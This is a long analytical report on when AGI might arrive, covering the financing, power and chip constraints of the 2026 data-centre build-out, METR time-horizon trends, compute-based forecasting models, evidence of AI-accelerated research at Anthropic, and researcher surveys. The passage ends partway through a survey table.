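The most direct test would be for an AI company to randomly vary how much research labour and experimental compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomised compute budgets and studies of how results change with scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such experiments would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of some human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

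It would be hard to estimate the elasticity from small changes, though. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5. A manager could hardly tell the difference, and it might not show up in a noisy experiment. With a hundred times the researchers, research effort rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58 but only doubles if it is 0.5. A company can't hire people on that scale for a test, but it could give the same project to one AI agent and then to a hundred, with the same chips for experiments each time.

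A company would also need to find out whether its experiments have to grow with its models. It could rank a set of new methods using small training runs, then test them at several larger sizes. The baseline version of Whitfill and Wu's model would look more realistic if the ranking held as the models grew, and the frontier version would look more realistic if the ranking kept changing.

AI companies could provide some useful information without any experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for automated researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to take a fixed ratio from a single report about OpenAI and apply it to every company. Several years of reported figures would replace that ratio.

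## Can the build-out be paid for, powered and continued?

The argument's first premise, that the build-out will multiply compute many times over, and the feedback loops that run through revenue and hardware all depend on companies continuing to buy chips. The premise has held so far, but it could fail in the next few years for lack of money, electricity or components, or because voters object.

### Revenue and spending in 2026

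Microsoft and Amazon are the only big cloud companies that disclose their AI revenue. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts their combined AI revenue at $60–70 billion a year, compared with about $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Some of that spending is not for AI, and much of it will earn nothing until the data centres open.

The build-out is straining free cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026 it was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. Over twelve months the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive, at $62 billion, but Fitzgerald calculates that this was 70% less than a year earlier.

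*Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reports that Alphabet had negative cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Its third-quarter figure was partly a matter of timing, since it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. But the rating agency S&P expects the free operating cash flow of six big spenders (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to be negative in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

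Borrowing covers part of the gap. The Business Times reports that the largest cloud companies issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. None of them is close to running out of money. Meta, for example, has over $82 billion in cash and securities. Still, Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom, has said that finance may limit AI more than chips or electricity, according to Reporter.gr's *Γιατί υποχωρούν οι τεχνολογικές μετοχές σε ολόκληρο τον κόσμο*.

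AI developers depend on investors even more. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was about $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $16.9 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined.

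Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but most of that was an accounting charge recorded because bonds that convert into Anthropic shares had risen in value. Its spending commitments are more worrying. Dina (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic has promised to buy $518 billion of compute and can cancel little of it. That is nearly eight years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

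### How much revenue would repay the spending?

The Business Times cites estimates that AI would have to earn about $2.5 trillion a year to cover current and planned capital expenditure. It does not give the underlying assumptions, which matter a great deal. These must include how long the assets last, what return investors require and how much of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff.

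Take the roughly $730 billion that the four companies expect to spend in 2026, and treat all of it as spending on AI. Suppose that, as at Alphabet, 65% goes on servers and networking with a life of six years and 35% on data centres, for which 20 years is a reasonable middle value. The yearly sum that repays an asset and its return follows the same formula as a mortgage:

yearly payment = cost × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

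Here i is the required return and n is the asset's life in years. At a return of 10%, the $475 billion of chips and networking needs about $109 billion a year and the $255 billion of buildings about $30 billion. The total is $139 billion. If half of revenue is left after running costs, the 2026 spending has to bring in about $280 billion a year for six years. Other assumptions give very different answers:

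| Life of chips | Required return | Share of revenue left after running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10% | 50% | $280 billion |
| 6 years | 15% | 50% | $330 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | 50% | $440 billion |
| 6 years | 10% | 25% | $560 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | 25% | $880 billion |

This covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent $1 trillion a year for six years, they would need about $2.3 trillion a year by the end under the assumptions in the top row, so the $2.5 trillion estimate is not outlandish.

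Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. It would take four companies of that size to cover the top row and 13 to cover the bottom one. The required return makes the least difference of the three assumptions. Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how long chips will last and how much competition will reduce margins.

### The case for a bubble

David Cahn, an investor at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments now being proposed". He was referring to plans for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres, when ChatGPT brought in about $12 billion a year and Anthropic $5 billion. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were increasingly building for customers who would use existing AI. He argued that Oracle,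 Meta, the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developers were betting on AGI just as Karpathy, Sutskever and others were becoming more cautious about it. He also feared that the race would delay AGI by drawing doctoral students out of universities and concentrating money on a single approach.

His claim can be quantified. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, cites a projection by the bank JP Morgan that 122 gigawatts of new data centres will cost $5–7 trillion. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost about $5 trillion and 250 gigawatts about $12 trillion. On the top-row assumptions, they would need to earn roughly $1.9 trillion and $4.7 trillion a year in revenue, respectively.

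A reader of Cahn's essay replied that fairly dull AI could be worth that much. The world produces about $110 trillion a year and pays half of it in wages. If AI raised output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1%, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year. But AI companies would receive only part of it. If competition let them keep a quarter, they would earn about $1 trillion, roughly half of what 100 gigawatts require. Cahn's claim is therefore persuasive for the most extravagant plans but much less so for 2026 spending, especially as Anthropic's revenue has grown about thirteenfold since he wrote.

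His earlier essay for Sequoia Capital, *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, also weakens the case for reading large spending as a bet on AGI. He argued that a company with no rivals would build slowly and wait to see how its first data centres performed. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build quickly because each fears that the others will take the land, the power and then the customers. Even building too much may be rational for a company rich enough to survive large losses.

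Gary Marcus doubts that AI companies can earn high margins. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that they all make more or less the same product, so none can charge much more than the others. Cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse. He compares the industry to airlines, which have high costs, face fierce competition and buy their equipment from other companies. His view corresponds to the rows in the table with a 25% margin, where the revenue needed doubles.

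The cloud companies' profit margins have so far been well above an airline's. Google Cloud made an operating profit of 36% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and AWS made about 39%, even after depreciation (the yearly charge for ageing assets). That charge will rise as new data centres open, and Alphabet's finance chief expects renting other companies' capacity to put pressure on margins. Marcus's argument also applies more to companies that develop models than to those that rent out machines. A price war among developers would first hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, and then the cloud companies that depend on their rent.

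Many investors had similar doubts that autumn. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on 29 October, their worst day ever. The next day the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 2.9%, and an index of chipmakers ended the month down more than 15%, according to National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*. On 5 November the Nasdaq lost another 5.5%, which IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) attributes to rising interest rates, fear of debt and the prospect of state limits on construction.

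Yet Anthropic sold shares two weeks later at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had expected, and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors had not given up on AI, but they had begun to distinguish between companies. Microsoft's shares rose when it reported positive free cash flow, on the same day that Alphabet reported negative free cash flow.

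### What the order books add

The companies' best reply to the critics is that customers have already signed for the capacity. Microsoft's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, stood at $677 billion in the autumn of 2026, up 73% in a year. Google Cloud's stood at $561 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is ORCL Stock Sliding Overnight?* gives $664 billion for Oracle, which brings the total to $1.9 trillion. Alphabet expects to turn more than 55% of Google Cloud's backlog into revenue within two years. That is over $150 billion a year, about a quarter more than Google Cloud's current annualised revenue.

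The value of a contract depends on whether the customer can pay, however. Anthropic's $518 billion of commitments equal more than a quarter of this total, though some are to other suppliers. Its ability to pay depends on its growth. Oracle relies heavily on OpenAI, which is still losing money. In November Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needs to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, including finance from its suppliers. With that funding Oracle can build the data centres, but it is still uncertain whether OpenAI can pay for them over the life of the contract.

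Supplier finance adds to the doubt. Nvidia, which is backing the first phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus, has also invested $30 billion in OpenAI, according to the Business Times. When a supplier helps fund its customer's purchases, sales can grow without new demand from outside the industry. Eventually banks, hospitals, shops and factories have to pay for the AI. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence of outside demand than any backlog, because it comes largely from people and companies that use the models.

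### Railways, fibre and chips

Optimists often compare the build-out to Britain's railway mania, which collapsed in 1847, and to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. In both cases the early investors lost their money, but the infrastructure remained for others to use. Telecommunications companies put roughly $500 billion into their networks, yet by 2001 only a few percent of the fibre in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of others failed, but the cables stayed in the ground and now carry internet traffic.

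AI chips could become obsolete before demand catches up. The Business Times estimates that a chip remains economical for only two to five years, because newer ones do much more with the same electricity. By contrast, a cable that lasts 30 years still has four-fifths of its life left after six. In the example above, after six years the chips would be worthless and the buildings would have 70% of their life left, so only about a quarter of the original investment would remain. The Week's *Supersized* cites *The Economist*'s view that the shells and the power supply could be put to other uses if AI disappoints.

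Evidence on how long chips stay useful is mixed. Microsoft is letting a 2023 agreement to rent chips from Oracle lapse, and according to Bloomberg the older Nvidia hardware no longer met its needs. ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* reports Oracle's reply that other customers renewed contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% more than the original price. Both accounts could be true. An old chip is valuable while new ones are scarce, but it loses most of that value if supply catches up or demand falls. The companies would then have to write off their chips just when their revenue was disappointing.

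A crash would affect AI progress differently from investors, because the chips would still work after their owners went bankrupt, and new owners could rent them out cheaply. Most of the world's AI compute is so new that it could run for several years after the last purchase, so total compute would level off rather than collapse. Researchers could still use it to improve their algorithms, but the first premise, which requires compute to keep multiplying, would be false for as long as the slump lasted.

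### Power, memory, chips and time

Even a company with unlimited money would have to wait for other things.

**Grid connection.** Chips bring in no revenue until they have electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in November 2025 that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". If 65% of Abilene's $31.2 billion went on chips and networking equipment that lasts six years, each year without a connection would waste about $3.4 billion of the equipment's value. Such an expensive delay can make it worthwhile for a developer to build its own power plant on the site, as Vantage plans to do in Shackelford County.

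**Power plants.** JP Morgan expects developers to build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030. That is about 24 gigawatts a year, equal to the output of 24 large reactors. The total is about a quarter of US electricity production, by the proportions in Aschenbrenner's table. Supplying it would take 47 gas plants the size of Shackelford's, or one every five or six weeks for five years. This is difficult but possible if the plants are spread over many countries. Powering a single 100-gigawatt cluster in the United States by 2030 would be far harder.

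**Memory.** An AI chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory chips next to it, so a memory shortage delays finished processors. Intel's data-centre revenue rose by 78% in the third quarter of 2026, but a memory shortage weakened its forecast, and its shares fell 28.6% in a day. Memory makers are adding so much capacity that investors fear a glut from 2029. If they are right, the shortage should ease within about three years.

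**Chip fabrication.** Training compute for the largest models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold. If both rates continued, the largest training run would need a share of the world's chips about 1.8 times as big each year, and a run that used 5% of them today would need all of them in about five years. Growth in training compute therefore has to slow towards the growth in chip production, unless factories expand much faster than they have lately. Buyers are reserving supply well ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, for energy and inventory as well as computing equipment, which is more than four times its current annual capital expenditure.

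**Construction.** Abilene's first building took about 16 months and the whole site about 28. Delays are common, and late suppliers left Microsoft's third-quarter spending about $5 billion below plan. Much of the capacity that will open in 2027 and 2028 is already under construction, so a halt in new investment would not affect the amount of compute for a year or two.

### Local opposition and the vote in Texas

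Developers with money and equipment still need permission to build. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counts roughly $200 billion in US projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026, according to the Business Times. This figure is the projects' total planned cost, which developers would have spread over several years, and it combines cancellations with delays that may last only months.

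In November the opposition reached state governments. Gina Hinojosa, a well-known critic of data centres, won the election for governor of Texas, where OpenAI has its Abilene and Shackelford sites. The research company Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on new data centres, according to *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), a strongly opinionated article from Freedom Bunker. These states contain 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the US total. The article adds that all of OpenAI's planned capacity is in states whose incoming governor backed a pause during the campaign. It also cites a Wells Fargo analyst who thinks 20–30% of the power due to go to data centres is at risk of delay.

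The 41% probably overstates the danger. If 158.6 gigawatts is 41% of the total, American developers have plans for about 387 gigawatts, more than three times what JP Morgan expects to be built by 2030. Most of those projects would never be built anyway, and some developers can move to another state. Politicians can also do less in office than they promised in a campaign. A pause on new approvals would have little effect on projects that are already approved, and Oracle describes Shackelford as fully permitted.

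The greater risk is to the next generation of sites. A 10-gigawatt campus has few possible locations because it needs land, gas or transmission lines, and a government willing to approve it. If several large states stopped approvals for two years, the pause would reduce compute mostly after 2028, when the path in Aschenbrenner's table would be hardest to keep to even without a pause.

### The size of the economy

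Even if every state welcomed data centres and every supplier delivered on time, spending could not outgrow the economy for long, as Aschenbrenner recognised. According to an *Economist* article republished by Mint in July 2026, America's biggest technology companies spent $450 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and are expected to spend $900 billion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027. These figures cover more companies than the totals for the big four. The table starts from $900 billion and assumes world output stays at $110 trillion.

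| Growth in spending each year | Passes 10% of world output | Passes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Genewein and colleagues' estimate) | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2 times (2025 to 2026) | 2030 | 2033 |
| 1.56 times (forecast for 2027) | 2032 | 2037 |

None of the trends in the table can continue to the last column, and it is hard to imagine one industry investing even a tenth of world output. Money would become harder to raise much earlier. In late 2025 JP Morgan thought that companies could raise the $700 billion needed for 2026 from their own cash and the market for safe bonds, but that the $1.4 trillion or more needed in 2030 would exceed what existing markets could supply. *The Economist*'s figure for 2027 is already that high.

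Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because each dollar buys more computation every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute companies buy is now growing about 3.75-fold a year. If spending stayed flat, it would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of less than two.

AI could raise the limit on spending by making the economy grow faster. To keep the build-out on its present path, the extra output would have to appear by about 2030, while companies can still increase their spending by borrowing and by using money from their other businesses. If it came later, compute would still multiply, but over a decade or more instead of a few years.

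## How do trends and models put a date on AGI?

Most dated forecasts of AGI begin with a trend. A forecaster chooses a measure of what AI can do, fits a curve to past results, decides what value would amount to AGI, and reads off when the curve will reach it. METR's time horizon has become the usual measure because its unit, hours of human work, is easy to grasp and because it has grown exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals. METR found that a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential did. It has seen no sign yet of growth levelling off.

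### METR's series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50% horizons in round numbers. The last row is METR's lower bound for a later model.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
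| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

(GPT-5's earlier figure of 2 hours 17 minutes came from a smaller set of tasks.)

The doubling time depends on the starting model. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. Between o1 and Opus 4.6 it doubled every 3.4 months.

Published estimates differ for the same reason. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with signs of a shorter one since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's January 2026 fit to models released since 2024 gave 89 days. Most later estimates are close to four months.

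The recent pace may not last. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster growth partly to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute.

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its test suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the 95% confidence interval for its horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the result was very noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those take people. For these reasons, METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

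Cotra's forecast shows how extrapolation can go wrong. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which would mean very little progress since January, so the evidence that she was wrong was weak.

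Other critics question the human completion times used in the comparison. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people on unrealistic tasks, and that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that remains untested.

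METR extended its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on capabilities that matter for AI research, which its full title also describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities have stayed on the exponential trend.

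### From 16 hours to a month and a year

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, a figure that Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) uses to explain METR's trend, and about 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings needed to get from 16 hours to a work-month is:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

The number of doublings needed to reach a work-year is log₂(2,000 / 16), or about 7. A forecaster then multiplies that number by the doubling time and counts forward from the start of April 2026.

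A system fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. If the standard is 80% success, the starting point is much lower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview, so each milestone takes two more doublings to reach.

| Doubling time | Work-month, 50% success | Work-year, 50% | Work-month, 80% | Work-year, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 | July 2027 | June 2028 |
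| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | January 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | May 2029 | June 2031 |

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the doubling time. If the true horizon in spring 2026 was half as long, every date moves later by one doubling time, or three to seven months. The effect of a wrong doubling time grows with the length of the forecast, and it accounts for a gap of three years in the last column.

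The dates in the table also depend on each doubling being as easy as the last. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis found that this was untrue at the short end of METR's scale, and nobody has the data to check it for tasks that take months. Megan Kinniment of METR has warned, as Infobae reports, that such projections rely on controlled tests and that growth could slow if hardware or training data become scarce.

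### What a slower build-out would do to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues turn the warning about hardware into a forecast. Extending METR's line assumes that whatever drove it will continue, and from 2019 to 2025 compute grew exponentially too. Their model connects the two in three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. In the data on Llama and Qwen models, 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.454%.
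2. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, so their rate of improvement depends on the growth of experimental compute. An estimate for OpenAI suggests that 1% more experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about 0.95% more efficient.
3. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, 1% more of each lengthens the horizon by 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89%.

By this estimate, ten times the research compute gives a horizon about 7.7 times as long. Similarly, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

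By the same numbers, a developer would have to multiply its research compute by about 14 to get from 16 hours to a work-month at 50% success, and by about 230 to get to a work-year. How soon that happens depends on the build-out. The table below uses Genewein and colleagues' estimates of how fast compute grows now and how fast it would grow if spending stayed flat, and assumes that a leading developer's research compute keeps pace with the total.

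| Compute grows each year by a factor of | Horizon doubles every | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (current pace) | 7 months | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 1.5 (flat spending) | 23 months | autumn 2032 | autumn 2039 |

A halt in the growth of spending would therefore delay a work-month by over four years and a work-year by more than nine.

Whitfill and colleagues' own scenario is less drastic. It follows OpenAI's projections from 2025, in which compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, a one-month horizon is delayed by four years at 50% success and by seven years at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

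The delay could be longer still, because the relationship between compute and horizons flattens slightly for the largest Llama and Qwen models. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Counting human researchers as a second input changes the effect of slower compute growth only slightly. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of horizons by 45% instead of 50%.

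These delays would shrink if automated researchers could find better algorithms without more chips. The recent pace is some evidence that progress does not depend on compute alone. In the model, today's growth in compute produces a doubling every seven months, so if the doubling time is now four months, something else has contributed. It might be the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which cannot be repeated for ever, or AI's own work on research, which could grow.

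### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project tries to include that feedback. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, overtakes the best AI researchers that summer and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year.

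The group later built a quantitative model, which has three stages.

An **automated coder** is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasters choose the time horizon that such a system would need, then project when growth in effective compute will produce a system with that horizon. They can also assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, on the theory that a system able to manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

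**Automated researcher.** Once coding takes little effort, progress depends on experimental compute and "research taste", the forecasters' term for the ability to choose the most informative experiments. This stage ends when AI has better taste than the best human researchers.

In the superintelligence stage, AI does all the research. As in Chan and colleagues' model, whether progress speeds up depends on whether researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, with a limited stock of chips for experiments.

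The main inputs are the trend in time horizons, the growth of compute, the ease of replacing compute with labour, the rate at which research taste improves and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Forecasters can measure the first two. They estimate the other three largely by judgement, and the later stages of the forecast depend most on these three.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They had switched to METR's newer data and shortened their doubling time by about a month, to between four and four and a half months. The shorter doubling time contributed to moving their forecasts by more than a year.

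The authors have also graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. Quantities such as benchmark scores had progressed about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65% of its original speed, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029.

These dates assume that companies advance as fast as is technically feasible, without a government pause, a long court case or a decision to put safety first. They should therefore be earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen. Developers have already begun to depart from this assumption. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers' recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved from other work.

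### Is progress already speeding up?

A straight line on METR's chart leaves out any acceleration from AI's own research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate in September was that the feedback fell short of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs. Two months later METR published the most detailed outside look at one company so far. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the development of better AI.)

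Naam converts this into dates with the rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the usual 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. At twice that rate, it would double every two months, and an 80% horizon of one work-year would arrive in late 2027 instead of March 2029. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi considers METR's finding several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

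The finding covers only abilities that are easy to measure, and outsiders can't check most of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than pulling ahead of them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, concluded that extra compute was not the cause.

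### Dates from the companies

AI companies mostly give early dates for AGI. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 but might take much longer. A year later Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies may set such targets partly to motivate their staff.

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, write that some tentative extrapolations date the automation of months-long AI research projects to mid-2028. The method used for the table of work-months and work-years gives the same date for a three-month project at 80% success, assuming a four-month doubling time.

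People inside these companies see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders don't. They also own shares, and their employers need investors who believe that AI will soon be worth far more. Anthropic, for example, went public in the same month that METR published its assessment. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete over their scores on METR's chart, and that the hope of keeping its line rising has helped drive spending on data centres. A forecast can therefore help bring about the compute growth it assumes.

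Chan and colleagues' date is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. Chan's co-authors include academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and together they ask governments to make companies disclose more and to prepare ways of restraining them.

### Naam's reading of real research tasks

Ramez Naam argues that these extrapolations measure the wrong thing. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. From this, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward correction for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and the curve in the original *AI 2027* gives horizons more than 100 times as long.

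Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR rates at ten hours might take one of OpenAI's engineers one hour. A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. Even a hundredfold gap would add fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

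Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. OpenAI stresses how much its agents have improved. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

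Both can be right. Fitting METR's type of curve through those two success rates, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives the following horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every five months at 50% success, close to METR's trend, but barely changed at 80%. This is a crude fit to two points a month, and it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than either range. Still, it suggests that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. The bottom row matters more for anyone who needs an agent that can work without supervision.

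In OpenAI's data, the success rate at a given task length may understate progress, because researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve. The kind of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

### How long a horizon would count as AGI?

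Nobody has agreed on how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as AGI. A work-month is a common choice because many real projects take about that long, but there is no deeper justification for it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that people had taken METR's chart as confirmation that AGI was five years away, although METR's paper says little about AGI.

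The choice of length matters less than one might expect because growth is exponential. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, or 12.3 doublings from 16 hours. With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one career in May 2030, less than two years after reaching one work-year.

The kind of task matters more. Newsroom America reports that, for METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI has to do such work as well as people do, forecasters need to know how quickly models' judgement is improving, and METR has only begun to collect that data. Judgement might improve as fast as programming but from a lower starting point, which would add a few years to the forecasts. It might also improve much more slowly, in which case the dates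 in the tables are of little use for predicting AGI.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of tasks. Calling progress fast, slow or exponential requires a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. A smooth exponential in hours of human work could correspond to steady, accelerating or slowing growth in the ability people mean by general intelligence, and the chart alone cannot show which.

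## What do surveys and forecasting platforms say, and how accurate have they been?

Surveys and forecasting platforms ask people when AGI will arrive. People can allow for things a fitted curve leaves out, such as a shortage of electricity or the need for a new idea. In the best-known surveys and on the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated year by which some form of AGI has a 50% chance of arriving ranges from 2028 to 2098. Most of that range comes from differences in how the questions are worded.

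### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest round, which the researchers answered in December 2024. They estimated when there would be a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of all four rounds.

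| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
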